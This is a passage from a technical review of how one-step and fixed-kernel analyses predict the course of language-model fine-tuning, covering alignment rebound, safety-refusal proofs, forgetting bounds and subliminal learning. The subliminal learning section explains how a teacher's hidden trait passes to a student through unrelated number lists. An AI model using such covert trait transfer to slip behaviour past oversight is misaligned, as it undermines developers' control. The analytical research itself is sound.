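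Because of sampling error, the scores also match less closely than the procedure suggests. The allowed difference for safety and film reviews was half a percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling error unless the score is close to 0% or 100%. The test for emergent misalignment had only 44 prompts. With one answer per prompt and a misalignment rate of 20%, the standard error would be six points, twice the allowed difference of three points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because the trend was steady across several tasks and three runs.

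### The elasticity account

The name "rebound" comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on why alignment is fragile. It proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. It distinguishes resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, from rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that distribution faster.

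Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. The model divides a limited capacity between a huge pretraining data set and a small alignment data set. Training on a little new data makes the model compress both less well, and they prove that the rate of this loss is inversely proportional to a data set's size, up to a constant. If the pretraining data set is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

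This theory describes a model that fits all three data sets together, with no gradient steps and no kernel. The order of training therefore has no effect, whereas in practice the model is trained on the alignment data after pretraining and on the new data last. The proof also assumes a particular distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation.

In the rebound experiments, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models that had seen more of the desired behaviour started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first, then slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

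Ji and colleagues take the slower decline as a sign that the models had come close to their pretraining distribution and were resisting further change. But the score for film reviews is the share of positive texts, and the factor $S(1-S)$ slows the fall of any such share as it approaches zero, with or without a pull towards pretraining. The factor alone can't explain why the models with more positive training ended up with lower scores, so this result is better evidence for Ji and colleagues' account.

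To test resistance, they saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and a later checkpoint may write more varied ones. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would correct for this.

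Later research still uses the elasticity account to explain why fine-tuning weakens alignment, for example *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). Huang and colleagues consider their results compatible with it, but point out that a pull towards the pretraining distribution doesn't explain why a longer first stage leaves log-probabilities higher. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If the imbalance in data is the main cause, changing the pretraining data should help, and Ji and colleagues mention cleaning it as an effective but expensive option. Huang and colleagues instead recommend more varied alignment data, which a developer can try without repeating pretraining.

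## What changes between steps, and when one-step results can be summed

Write $\ell_o(\theta)$ for the log-probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the observed answer. For a one-token answer $y_o$, the change over a run of $T$ gradient steps is

$$\ell_o(\theta_T) - \ell_o(\theta_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( -\eta\,\big[A_t\,K_t\,G_t\big]_{y_o} + R_t \Big)$$

The subscript $t$ means that each factor uses the parameters after $t$ steps and the example that the next step trains on. $R_t$ is the remainder of that step. The equation is exact because the changes in the single steps add up to the change over the whole run. But only the first term is available before training starts.

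### Three ways to use the sum

| Use | What it requires | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the first step by the number of steps | One measurement at the starting parameters | It ignores every change in $A$, $K$ and $G$ |
| Freeze the kernel and solve for the path | The starting logits, and the starting kernel between all the examples | It ignores changes in $K$ |
| Measure every term along the run | Gradients at every step, or at frequent checkpoints | It leaves out the remainders, and comes too late for a prediction |

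In the five-step example of supervised fine-tuning, where the kernel was constant, the log-probability of token 3 rose by 1.79. Multiplying the first step's change by five predicts a rise of 3.09. Adding up the five first-order terms, each computed at that step's parameters, gives 1.92, and solving for the path with a frozen kernel gives exactly 1.79.

The second use goes back to Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), who state their main result in the title *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*. In the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs follow the path of its linear approximation at the starting parameters. With a squared-error loss, this path has a formula. The starting errors on the training examples split into components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel, and each component shrinks at its own rate. With small steps, the output on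 an observed example changes by

$$\Delta f_o(t) = \sum_i c_i\,\big(1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\big)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of component $i$ and $c_i$ is the amount it contributes in the end. Suppose there are two components, with $c_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$, and $c_2 = -3$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. The output at first rises, because the fast component dominates. It peaks when $\eta t$ is about 1.3, returns to its starting value at about 4, and finally settles 2 below where it began. The first step has the wrong sign for the whole run even though the model has a constant kernel and no softmax.

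With a softmax, one has to compute the path numerically by repeatedly updating the logits with the same kernel. This is impractical for a language model because the kernels for a single pair of answers can take up 100 terabytes.

TracIn is an example of the third use, usually with a limited number of checkpoints. Its sum measures how much each example changed the observed loss at the steps where the model trained on it. It doesn't measure what would have happened without the example, because leaving it out also changes the parameters at all later steps. Suppose an early example moves the parameters in a direction in which the average loss on the other examples has curvature $h$. Each later step shrinks that displacement by a factor of about $1 - \eta h$, so after $T$ more steps a fraction $e^{-\eta h T}$ is left, which is about 5% if $\eta h T$ is 3. TracIn still assigns the full effect to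 the early example and the reversal to the later ones.

### Errors that shrink with the learning rate, and errors that don't

Each remainder is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}C\eta^2 g^2$, where $C$ bounds the curvature of the log-probability and $g$ the length of the gradient. Over $T$ steps the remainders therefore add up to at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,C g^2\,(\eta T)\,\eta$$

The product $\eta T$ measures training length. If a developer takes ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate, $\eta T$ stays the same and the bound falls to a tenth of its value. In the four-token example, the error in the summed first-order terms is 0.132 after five steps and about 0.012 after fifty steps of one-tenth the size.

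Kernel change doesn't shrink in this way. As the steps get smaller at a fixed training length, the parameters approach a smooth path with a definite end, and the kernel at that end differs from the starting kernel by a definite amount. A very small network shows this. It has $n$ pairs of parameters and one output,

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$$

Every $a_i$ starts at 1, half of the $b_i$ start at 1 and the other half at −1, so the output starts at 0 and the kernel at 2. If training with very small steps then moves the output to $f$, the kernel becomes

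$$K = 2\sqrt{1 + f^2/n}$$

Moving the output to 3 raises the kernel from 2 to 3.61 in a network with 4 pairs, to 2.09 with 100 pairs and to 2.0009 with 10,000. The learning rate does not appear in the formula. The kernel stays stable when the network is wide or the output changes little. This fits the finding by Malladi and colleagues that a fixed kernel works better when the pretrained model already does the task fairly well.

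Some effects of training appear only after the first step. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) analyse a transformer that consists only of attention layers and starts from very small random weights. They prove that early in training, each weight matrix stays close to a simple expression in the statistics of the text. After $s$ steps, the output matrix is close to $s\eta$ times a matrix that records which tokens follow which. The matrices that determine what information attention passes on (the value matrices) are close to $\tfrac{1}{2}s(s-1)\eta^2$ times another matrix. This expression is zero after one step because the gradient of the value matrices passes through the output matrix, which has to grow first. For the matrices that determine which tokens attention draws on, the leading term is zero until the third step. Extrapolating from the first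 step would therefore predict a model that only ever learns pairs of neighbouring tokens.

The theorem requires a learning rate of at least one divided by the sequence length and limits the number of steps in proportion to one divided by the learning rate, so it covers at most 40 steps for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Im and colleagues report that the learned weights matched their expressions beyond this early stage. A pretrained model's weights don't start near zero, but LoRA partly recreates that condition because one part of its kernel is zero at the first step.

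### Why the order of training matters

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on examples A and B at the starting parameters, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices of second derivatives of those losses. A step on A moves the parameters by $-\eta g_A$. By the time of the step on B, the gradient of B's loss has changed from $g_B$ to about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two steps together give

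$$\theta_{AB} = \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A + O(\eta^3)$$

Swapping A and B gives the result of the opposite order, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,\big(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B\big) + O(\eta^3)$$

To first order, then, swapping two steps makes no difference. To second order, an example usually ends with a higher probability if its step comes last. In the four-token example, with one step on token 2 and one on token 3, token 3 ends at 17.6% if its step comes last and 16.8% if it comes first. Token 2 ends at 37.5% if its step comes last and 35.4% if it comes first. The order matters here even though the kernel is constant, because the first step changes the probabilities and therefore the residual in the second step.

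Over a whole run, how much the order of steps matters depends on how well the developer has mixed the data. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps on A and 1,000 on B. If they alternate, turning A, B, A, B into B, A, B, A takes 1,000 swaps of neighbouring steps. Each swap has an effect proportional to $\eta^2$, so the total is proportional to $(\eta T)\,\eta$. With the training length $\eta T$ fixed, this total shrinks with the learning rate, as the remainders do. If all the steps on A come first, moving them behind the steps on B takes a million swaps. The total is then proportional to $(\eta T)^2$, so lowering the learning rate at fixed $\eta T$ does not reduce it. One-step reasoning is therefore much more reliable for shuffled data than for training in stages, such as SFT on one data set followed by SFT on another.

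### Optimiser memory and data the model writes itself

With the usual setting, Adam's running average gives a new gradient a weight of 10%, and that weight shrinks by a tenth at each later step. An example therefore has a tenth of its influence at its own step, and about 35% is still to come ten steps later. If the gradients and Adam's scaling factors change slowly, the averaging mostly delays the influence and changes its sum over the run very little.

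At Adam's first step there are no earlier gradients, and Adam corrects for this by giving the current one its full weight. A one-step experiment with a fresh optimiser therefore shows a far more concentrated effect than the same example would have in the middle of a run. Adam's scaling factors typically depend on all the examples from about the last 1,000 steps, so the update can't be divided cleanly among examples. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which adds a term to the sum that doesn't come from any example.

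In reinforcement learning, the examples depend on the earlier steps. The equation at the start of this section still holds for the answers the model sampled, but two runs with the same starting parameters and prompts will sample different answers and so add up different terms. Part of the difference between runs is noise. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, every draw has an advantage of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The average change in the log-odds is zero at every step, but each of the first draws moves them up or down by about 0.1. After 100 steps they have typically drifted by about 1, enough to turn an even split into 73% and 27%. GRPO avoids this exact case by subtracting the group's average reward, but random errors in the reward can cause the same kind of drift.

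At a fixed training length, lowering the learning rate reduces such drift but not the feedback from training on the model's own samples. When a rewarded token becomes more probable, the model samples and trains on it more often, so the average step grows. Solving for the path in advance would require knowing the kernel and the reward of every answer the model might write.

### Fixed kernels and relative stability

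In the fixed-kernel regime, also called lazy training, each entry of the kernel stays close to its starting value. The starting kernel then determines how strongly training on one example affects the model's predictions on another throughout the run, although the residuals and centring matrices still change.

Ren and Sutherland make a weaker assumption, relative stability, which means that the examples with the strongest influence on one another at the start remain roughly the strongest later on. The kernel as a whole may still grow or shrink. If it changed only by a common factor, $K_t = c_t K_0$, this would hardly matter, because multiplying the kernel by $c_t$ affects the outputs in the same way as multiplying the learning rate by $c_t$. With small steps, the model would follow the same path at a different speed. But a stable ranking doesn't imply a common factor. If the kernel between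 examples A and B starts out larger than the one between A and C, the first could double while the second grows by half, and the ranking would stay the same.

In the thesis, Ren supports the assumption by tracking the Frobenius norm of the kernel between each digit and the others as the digit classifier trains. The experiment also tracks how much the kernel changes between successive measurements. Neither quantity is enough to justify summing one-step effects. The norm has no sign, so it can stay constant while an influence turns from helpful to harmful. Small successive changes can also add up. A kernel that grows by 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps ends up 2.7 times as large.

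Huang and colleagues assume relative stability in their account of how alignment changes, and cite Ren and Sutherland's tests on language models, which covered short runs of full-parameter SFT on base models. Huang and colleagues' one-step theorem does not need this assumption, but their explanation of the three-stage experiments does. Even a stable ranking would not be enough for that explanation, because the driving and rebound terms depend on the signs of the kernel's entries. Huang and colleagues also suggest that durable alignment probably requires training that leaves the regime their theory describes, in which case the theory would work best for alignment that is easiest to undo.

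Other work assumes the stronger condition. *LARK* (2026), a method for choosing which worked solutions to train a reasoning model on, assumes lazy training to justify one of its bounds. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a proof that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning of a pretrained network containing transformer decoders, if the network is wide enough. This result makes the assumption more plausible for large models, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model is wide enough for a particular run.

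### Measurements in language models

Few studies so far have directly measured how the kernel changes during fine-tuning. In the earlier finding, a language model's kernel changed in size but kept almost the same direction. This is close to the case where the whole kernel is scaled by a common factor, which leaves the path the same. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the kernel's relative change stayed near zero under reinforcement learning and varied more under SFT. The model's internal features also changed very little during reinforcement learning.

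They also compared the trained model with a linear approximation, computed by taking the starting model's logits and adding their starting gradients multiplied by the total change in the parameters. The approximation's output distributions were often close to the trained model's, which is good evidence that the model was nearly linear over that change in the parameters. However, the approximation uses the total parameter change from the finished run, so its success doesn't show that the outcome could have been calculated beforehand. That would also require predicting which answers the model would sample and which of them would be right.

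Nguyen and colleagues think lazy training is one reason reinforcement learning mostly improves performance on problems the model can already solve. They tested this on a digit classifier, where they could make some digits common in the pretraining data and others rare. The more uneven the data, the longer reinforcement learning took to master the rare digits, and the less well the starting kernel matched their correct labels. In a fixed-kernel model, a poor match means that the errors lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, where errors shrink slowly.

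When the classifier was trained mainly on the rare digits, the share of images it got right at least once in several attempts rose at first, then fell with longer training, while the loss on the common digits rose steadily. The researchers suggest that long training on hard problems takes a model out of the lazy regime. If so, the fixed kernel describes a short run on familiar problems fairly well but a long run on unfamiliar problems poorly, so whether it applies to a given model depends on the length of the run and the problems used.

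### Influence that changes sign

Training on one example can reduce the loss on another at one stage of training and increase it at a later stage. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) shows this in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of living things. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then to make finer distinctions, such as between dogs and cats. Training on "dog" reduces the loss on "sparrow" during the first stage, because both are animals, but increases it during the second, because the network is then learning how the two differ.

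The researchers checked this by retraining the network without "dog" and comparing the losses on the other items over time. They also removed items for only short periods of training. Removing an item made the most difference during the period when, by their measure, its influence peaked. This is strong evidence that timing matters in this network.

One example's influence on another can change sign even if the kernel stays fixed. Suppose the kernel between "dog" and "sparrow" is a fixed positive number that acts separately on each of two features. The target for "animal" is 2 for both items, and the target for "mammal rather than bird" is 1 for the dog and −1 for the sparrow. If all outputs start at zero, the inner product of the two residuals is 4 − 1 = 3, so a step on either item reduces the error on the other. Once the network has learned the "animal" feature, the inner product is −1,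 and a step on either item increases the error on the other. A developer who measures the kernel but not the residuals would miss this reversal.

Lee and colleagues explain sharp changes with a theory in which training passes through distinct phases. They measure influence as the negative covariance between the losses on two examples, over random parameter settings near the current one. If the settings fall into two phases, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, the covariance includes the term

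$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$. The factor $\pi_U \pi_V$ is largest when the shares are equal, so influence should peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the phases disagree most.

They report similar sudden changes in language models, for example in the influence of tokens that separate parts of a text or continue a repeated pattern. These changes coincided with known stages in which models acquire basic skills. A short fine-tuning run may not include any such change, so the result gives more reason for caution about long runs than about ordinary fine-tuning.

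### A proof about the first few tokens of a refusal

We can sometimes bound every term in the sum without knowing the path. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* to explain why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They assume that after a certain position, the base model gives each next token in the safety data a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. For example, once an answer has begun with "I cannot", the base model is already very likely to continue it as the safety data does.

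Logit changes have little effect when one token is almost certain, and Lyu and colleagues use this to show that one step of SFT or DPO changes the late probabilities by at most

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\eta g + \tfrac{1}{2} B\,\eta^2 g^2$$

Here $g$ is the length of the loss gradient, $C$ bounds the gradient of the late logits, and $B$ bounds the second derivatives of the late probabilities. After the step, the late tokens are still nearly certain, but with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. By induction, the same argument covers the whole run as long as $\epsilon$ stays small.

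To keep the total change in the late probabilities below a tolerance $\delta$ over $K$ steps, the proof requires

$$\eta K \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \delta} - \sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha\, g_{\max}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting value of $\epsilon$, $g_{\max}$ is the largest gradient length and $\alpha$ depends on $B$ and $C$. This limits the training length, so a developer who wants twice as many steps must halve the learning rate. The proof does go beyond one step, but it covers only runs in which the parameters don't move far.

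The theorem's bound could be tighter. The matrix of derivatives of the softmax has no negative eigenvalues, so its norm is at most the sum of its diagonal entries, which is below $2\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives a bound of 0.02 instead of the 0.14 in the proof, so late tokens that really are nearly certain are better protected than the theorem guarantees.

The main problem is that next-token predictions usually aren't nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first positions, but levelled off closer to 0.5 than to 1. They regard this as support for a softer version of the assumption, since the same continuation can be worded in many ways. But at a probability of 0.5, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$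 is 1 and the bound provides no protection. An average of 0.5 could also hide a mixture of nearly certain and very uncertain tokens. The argument would then protect the nearly certain ones wherever they appear in the answer, and position would matter less.

Even a small tolerance can matter in a long answer. If training gives the model a 1% chance of leaving the refusal at each of 100 late positions, it will leave the refusal in 63% of answers. The proof also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens, and it covers plain gradient descent, whereas the researchers trained with AdamW. It explains well why late tokens can stay the same, but it doesn't show that they do in the models measured.

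### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) compares a theorem about one step with experiments that ran for many passes through the data. In one experiment, a teacher model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on these lists for ten passes. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before training, although the lists never mentioned owls.

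In the theorem, a teacher and a student start with the same parameters. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, and the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student's step also lowers $\mathcal{L}_T$, unless the two parameter changes are orthogonal.

The one-step formula shows why. Let the teacher's parameters change by $\varepsilon v$, where $v$ is minus the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_T$, and let $J$ be the gradient of the logits on one of the student's inputs. The teacher's logits on that input change by $\varepsilon J v$, and its probabilities by $\varepsilon P J v$, where $P = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$. The student's residual is its own probabilities minus the teacher's, or $-\varepsilon P J v$. The student's step is therefore $\eta\varepsilon\, J^\top P J v$, and to first order it changes the teacher's loss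 by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_T \approx -\eta\,\varepsilon\; v^\top J^\top P J\, v$$

The product $v^\top J^\top P J v$ is the variance, under the model's probabilities, of the logit changes that the teacher's step caused. A variance can't be negative, so the student can't move against the teacher. The variance is zero only if the teacher's step left all the probabilities on that input unchanged.

With a fixed kernel, the argument extends to many steps. Suppose the logits are linear in the parameters and the student minimises the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. After $t$ steps, the student's parameters have changed by

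$$\varepsilon\,\big[I - (I - \eta M)^t\big]\,v$$

where $M$ is the average of $J^\top J$ over the inputs. As long as the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable, the matrix in brackets has no negative eigenvalues, so the student's total change never points away from the teacher's. For the teacher's loss to fall as well, that loss must keep decreasing in the direction $v$ over the distance the student travels. If the kernel changes substantially during the run, neither condition is guaranteed.

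The owl experiment differs from the theorem's setup in other ways too. The teacher got its preference from an instruction in its prompt, so there was no gradient step for the student to follow. The student trained on a limited sample of filtered text instead of the teacher's full output probabilities, and in later passes it could memorise that sample. The theorem also gives only the direction of the effect, so it can't explain the size of the rise, from 12% to over 60%.

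The best evidence that the mechanism is relevant is that the trait usually failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. The theorem doesn't apply to such pairs because their parameters don't correspond. For teachers that acquired a trait through fine-tuning, researchers could test the link more directly by computing the inner product of the teacher's and student's parameter changes at several checkpoints and checking whether the trait grows with it.

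## Can measurements at the start predict a whole fine-tuning run?

Before teaching a model new facts, a developer may want to know which old facts the training will make it forget. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict this for short fine-tuning runs. Their first-order model predicted the effects of small parameter changes almost perfectly, but their predictions of forgetting based on it failed. They had more success using it only to set an upper limit on the probability of forgetting.

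### How a run responds to a small push

Each experiment protected 64 facts and trained the model on others. Most experiments used invented facts. The model first learned to match each of 320 made-up names, including the 64 protected ones, to one of four labels, and then learned 128 new matches. Other experiments protected true facts that the model already knew and taught it false statements about other subjects. The models had 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Training used LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 40 steps, or 80 in one study.

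A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable of three wrong answers. Su and Zhang measured the margins every ten steps and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check.

The experiment began with a reference run that used a fixed order of training batches. Two replays then started from a chosen step of that run and used the same remaining batches. One started with the parameters moved a distance of 0.02 in some direction, and the other with them moved the same distance in the opposite direction. If the two replays end with margins of 0.72 and 0.70, the response coefficient for that direction is (0.72 − 0.70)/0.04 = 0.5, where 0.04 is the distance between the two starting points. The experiment used eight directions, derived from the gradients of the protected facts' margins.

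These probes capture more than the one-step formula does, because every update after the push changes the displacement that the push caused. For plain gradient descent without clipping, the coefficient for a push in direction $b$ at step $s$ is approximately

$$q_{T,s} \approx b^\top (I-\eta H_s)(I-\eta H_{s+1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{T-1})\,\nabla_\theta Y(\theta_T)$$

where $H_u$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $u$ and $Y(\theta_T)$ is the fact's margin at the end. The estimate is first-order in the size of the push, but it takes all the later training steps into account. It also needs a complete reference run, so a developer can't obtain it from the starting parameters alone.

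To test the coefficients, Su and Zhang moved the parameters in random combinations of the eight directions and compared the predicted changes in margin with the measured ones. In 15 tests on six models, the correlations were between 0.974 and 0.998. Doubling the size of the move multiplied the change in margin by 1.92 to 2.06 throughout the run, close to the factor of 2 that a linear model predicts.

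With Adam, the response stopped growing in proportion to the push after about ten steps. This may be because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, so a slight change in a gradient close to zero can reverse a sizeable update. The main experiments therefore used SGD, although most fine-tuning uses Adam.

### Why accurate responses did not predict forgetting

The researchers also made five predictions about forgetting and how runs develop. They set the criteria for success in advance and tested each prediction on new data, and all five failed.

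| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each fact would be forgotten | Average error of 6.0 percentage points, above the limit of 5 |
| Changing the direction of added noise would change the forgetting rate by 14.5 points | A change of 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 10.5 |
| A measure of how the coefficients drift would rank facts by prediction error | The rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
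| Models with the same margins would have the same distribution of futures | The distributions differed (p = 0.00035) |
| Two directions would be enough to predict how runs diverge | They predicted how far the runs diverged, but not in which direction |

The first prediction missed its target by only one percentage point, and its errors were all false alarms. The fourth result is a more serious failure, because it means that two models can give the same answers with the same confidence and still respond differently to further training. This agrees with the relearning experiments, in which models with equal behaviour scores relearned at different speeds.

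One reason for the failures in Qwen3-0.6B is the size of the parameter changes. Su and Zhang had tested the coefficients only up to a distance of 0.080, where the relative error was already 37%. A typical protected fact had a margin of 0.71 and a response of 0.50 per unit of distance, so the parameters would have to move about 1.4 for the model to forget it, or 18 times the largest tested distance. This estimate is approximate because it is a linear extrapolation. Random differences between batches alone moved the parameters by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run went far beyond the tested region.

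Two theorems concern what such local tests can establish. The first compares the real training process with a local model of it. Suppose we run the two side by side and let them make the same random choices whenever possible. They can reach different outcomes only if the local model makes an error at some step or the parameters leave the region where it was checked. The error in the predicted probability of any event is therefore at most the sum of the errors at each step plus the probability of leaving the region. If the local model's error is 0.1 percentage points at each of 40 steps and 2% of runs leave the region, the total error is at most 6 points. If every run leaves the region, as with Qwen3-0.6B, the limit is 100 points, which any prediction would satisfy.

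The second theorem shows that more precise local measurements can't solve this problem. For any region, one can construct two smooth systems that behave identically inside it but differently outside. Their derivatives can match up to any chosen order, even when an event is certain in one system and impossible in the other. A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the tested region to know that a language model doesn't change abruptly just beyond it. The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show that real models change this way.

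### Limiting the probability of forgetting

Su and Zhang then asked how likely it is that random differences between batches will carry a fact's margin from its path in the reference run down to almost zero. The answer depends largely on two quantities, $a$ and $R$. The distance $a$ is the fact's lowest margin in the reference run minus a safety allowance of 0.01. The coefficient change $R$ measures how much the fact's response coefficients change during the run, converted into the largest effect this could have on the margin:

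$$R = 2\eta\,g \max_{t} \sum_{s<t} \|q_{t,s} - q_{T,s}\|$$

Here $g$ is the length at which training clips the gradients. If $R$ is smaller than $a$, the probability that the margin falls below 0.01 at any check is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\,\big(V + c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right)$$

where $V$ is an estimate of the total variance that the batches add to the margin, with a safety factor of 2, and $c$ is the most that one batch can change it. The formula comes from Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random steps is likely to stray if the steps have an average of zero.

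For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.02, training clips gradients to a length of 1, and the response coefficients have a length of at most 1. Then $c$ is 2 × 0.02 × 1 × 1 = 0.04. Suppose also that $V$ is 0.01 and the lowest margin in the reference run is 0.61, so $a$ is 0.60. At a margin of 0.61, the correct answer is about 1.8 times as probable as its strongest rival.

| Coefficient change $R$ | Upper limit on the probability |
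|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% |
| 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 0.40 | 21% |
| 0.60 or more | No limit |

Su and Zhang certify a fact as safe if this limit is below 5%, so they would certify this one at the first two values of $R$. In this example, $R$ reaches 0.60 if the coefficients change by an average of 0.5 over 30 steps. That calculation assumes every batch moves the margin as far as possible in the worst direction, so $R$ usually overstates the real effect greatly.

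### Where the limit held and where it failed

They tested the limits in 112 conditions, each a different combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. In most conditions they repeated the training 32 times, with a different order of batches each time. They counted a limit as violated if a fact was forgotten significantly more often than the limit allowed. The last column of the table counts each certified fact once for every run.

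| Version of the limit | Facts certified | Conditions with a violation | Certified facts forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring $R$ | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 |
| Separate coefficients for each check | 74.5% | 5 | 188 of 109,264 |
| Including $R$ | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Ignoring $R$, with the largest possible variance | 17.3% | 0 | 0 of 24,688 |

The version that ignores $R$ failed on 34 facts, all with $R \geq a$. On these facts, the spread of the final margins across the repeated runs was typically 14.6 times as large as predicted. The failures therefore come from a breakdown of the first-order model, and adding a missing correction would not repair it. The version with separate coefficients for each check doesn't need $R$, but it also failed, and only on facts with $R \geq a$, which supports this explanation. If a fact's response changes a great deal during one run, coefficients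 from that run predict other runs poorly.

The condition $R \geq a$ is a very cautious warning. In the earlier experiments, more than half of the facts certified by the version without $R$ met this condition, and most of those survived every run. Including $R$ therefore protects against bad predictions by leaving most of the certified facts without a prediction.

The complete version also performed better than its theory justifies. The variance estimate was too low for 59% of the facts with $R < a$, even with the safety factor, but the limit still held because nearly all the certified facts were far from being forgotten. None of the facts with $R < a$ was forgotten in any run, including those that the complete version didn't certify, so its success came mostly from the simple comparison of $R$ with $a$.

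Su and Zhang noticed the pattern only after looking at some of the results. They then preregistered two confirmatory tests, with 43 new conditions in total. The limit including $R$ held in all of them. The version without $R$ failed on only three facts, each with $R \geq a$. The second test had required at least five failures to draw a conclusion about where they occur, so the evidence on that comes mainly from the exploratory results. The second test was also rather easy to pass, because no eligible fact was forgotten in 13 of its 24 conditions.

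Testing on new data is important because an earlier rule for when it is safe to ignore $R$ failed its preregistered test on new starting models, even though it had worked in all the earlier conditions. That rule applied to each condition as a whole.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the linear model. Extending it to the real model would require the two models' margins to stay within a known distance of each other throughout the run, which Su and Zhang haven't verified. With 32 runs, a fact with a limit of 5% counts as a violation only if it is forgotten at least eight times, so a single condition can reveal only large errors. The pooled counts in the table are better evidence against small errors.

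Compute is another obstacle. The probes for a 40-step run typically take as much compute as 38 complete runs, and those for an 80-step run take as much as 68. A developer could instead repeat the training 59 times. If a fact survives every run, the developer can be 95% confident that its probability of being forgotten is below 5%. At 80 steps, this direct test takes less compute than the probes. If the developer kept the probes equally spaced, probing a 940-step run would take several hundred times as much compute as the run itself.

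A developer who plans to fine-tune only once would do better to train the model and test it. The limits are more useful to a company that repeats the same update many times from one starting model, for instance to adapt it for different users. Measurements from one starting model don't carry over to another. With the same settings, Qwen3-0.6B forgot a protected fact anywhere from 0 to 233 times, depending on the seed.

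### Fast changes in behaviour and slow changes inside the model

Some effects of a long run are barely visible in the first gradient. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that training can quickly stop a model from producing certain kinds of text, while the internal features behind that text last far longer.

They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial language. In their main experiment, the language had rules at four levels, and at each level a symbol could be expanded in six equally likely ways, much as several phrases can express one meaning. They then deleted three of the six expansions and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other three. They tracked the model's behaviour by counting how often its output used the deleted expansions. To track its features, they replaced one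 phrase in a sequence with an equivalent phrase from a deleted expansion and measured how much the model's internal representation changed.

The model's use of deleted rules fell quickly from about 50% to almost zero. Its features continued to represent deleted and kept phrases as equivalent for orders of magnitude more steps before beginning to separate them. Fine-tuning lasted up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining in this experiment.

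The first gradient predicted the relative timing of the fast change well. Luo and colleagues calculated its size for a model with fixed features and predicted that the time to suppress a rule at level $\ell$ is proportional to $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of rules kept. With three rules kept, suppression at the fourth level should take $3^{1.5}$, or about 5.2, times as long as at the first. The measured curves for all four levels agreed with this prediction.

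However, this success doesn't mean that training was linear. The researchers also trained a linear approximation that used the pretrained model's gradients throughout. It matched the real model's timing at the first level but was too slow at the others. At those higher levels, the first-step calculation still gives the right pattern even though its assumptions don't hold. The researchers consider why this happens an open problem.

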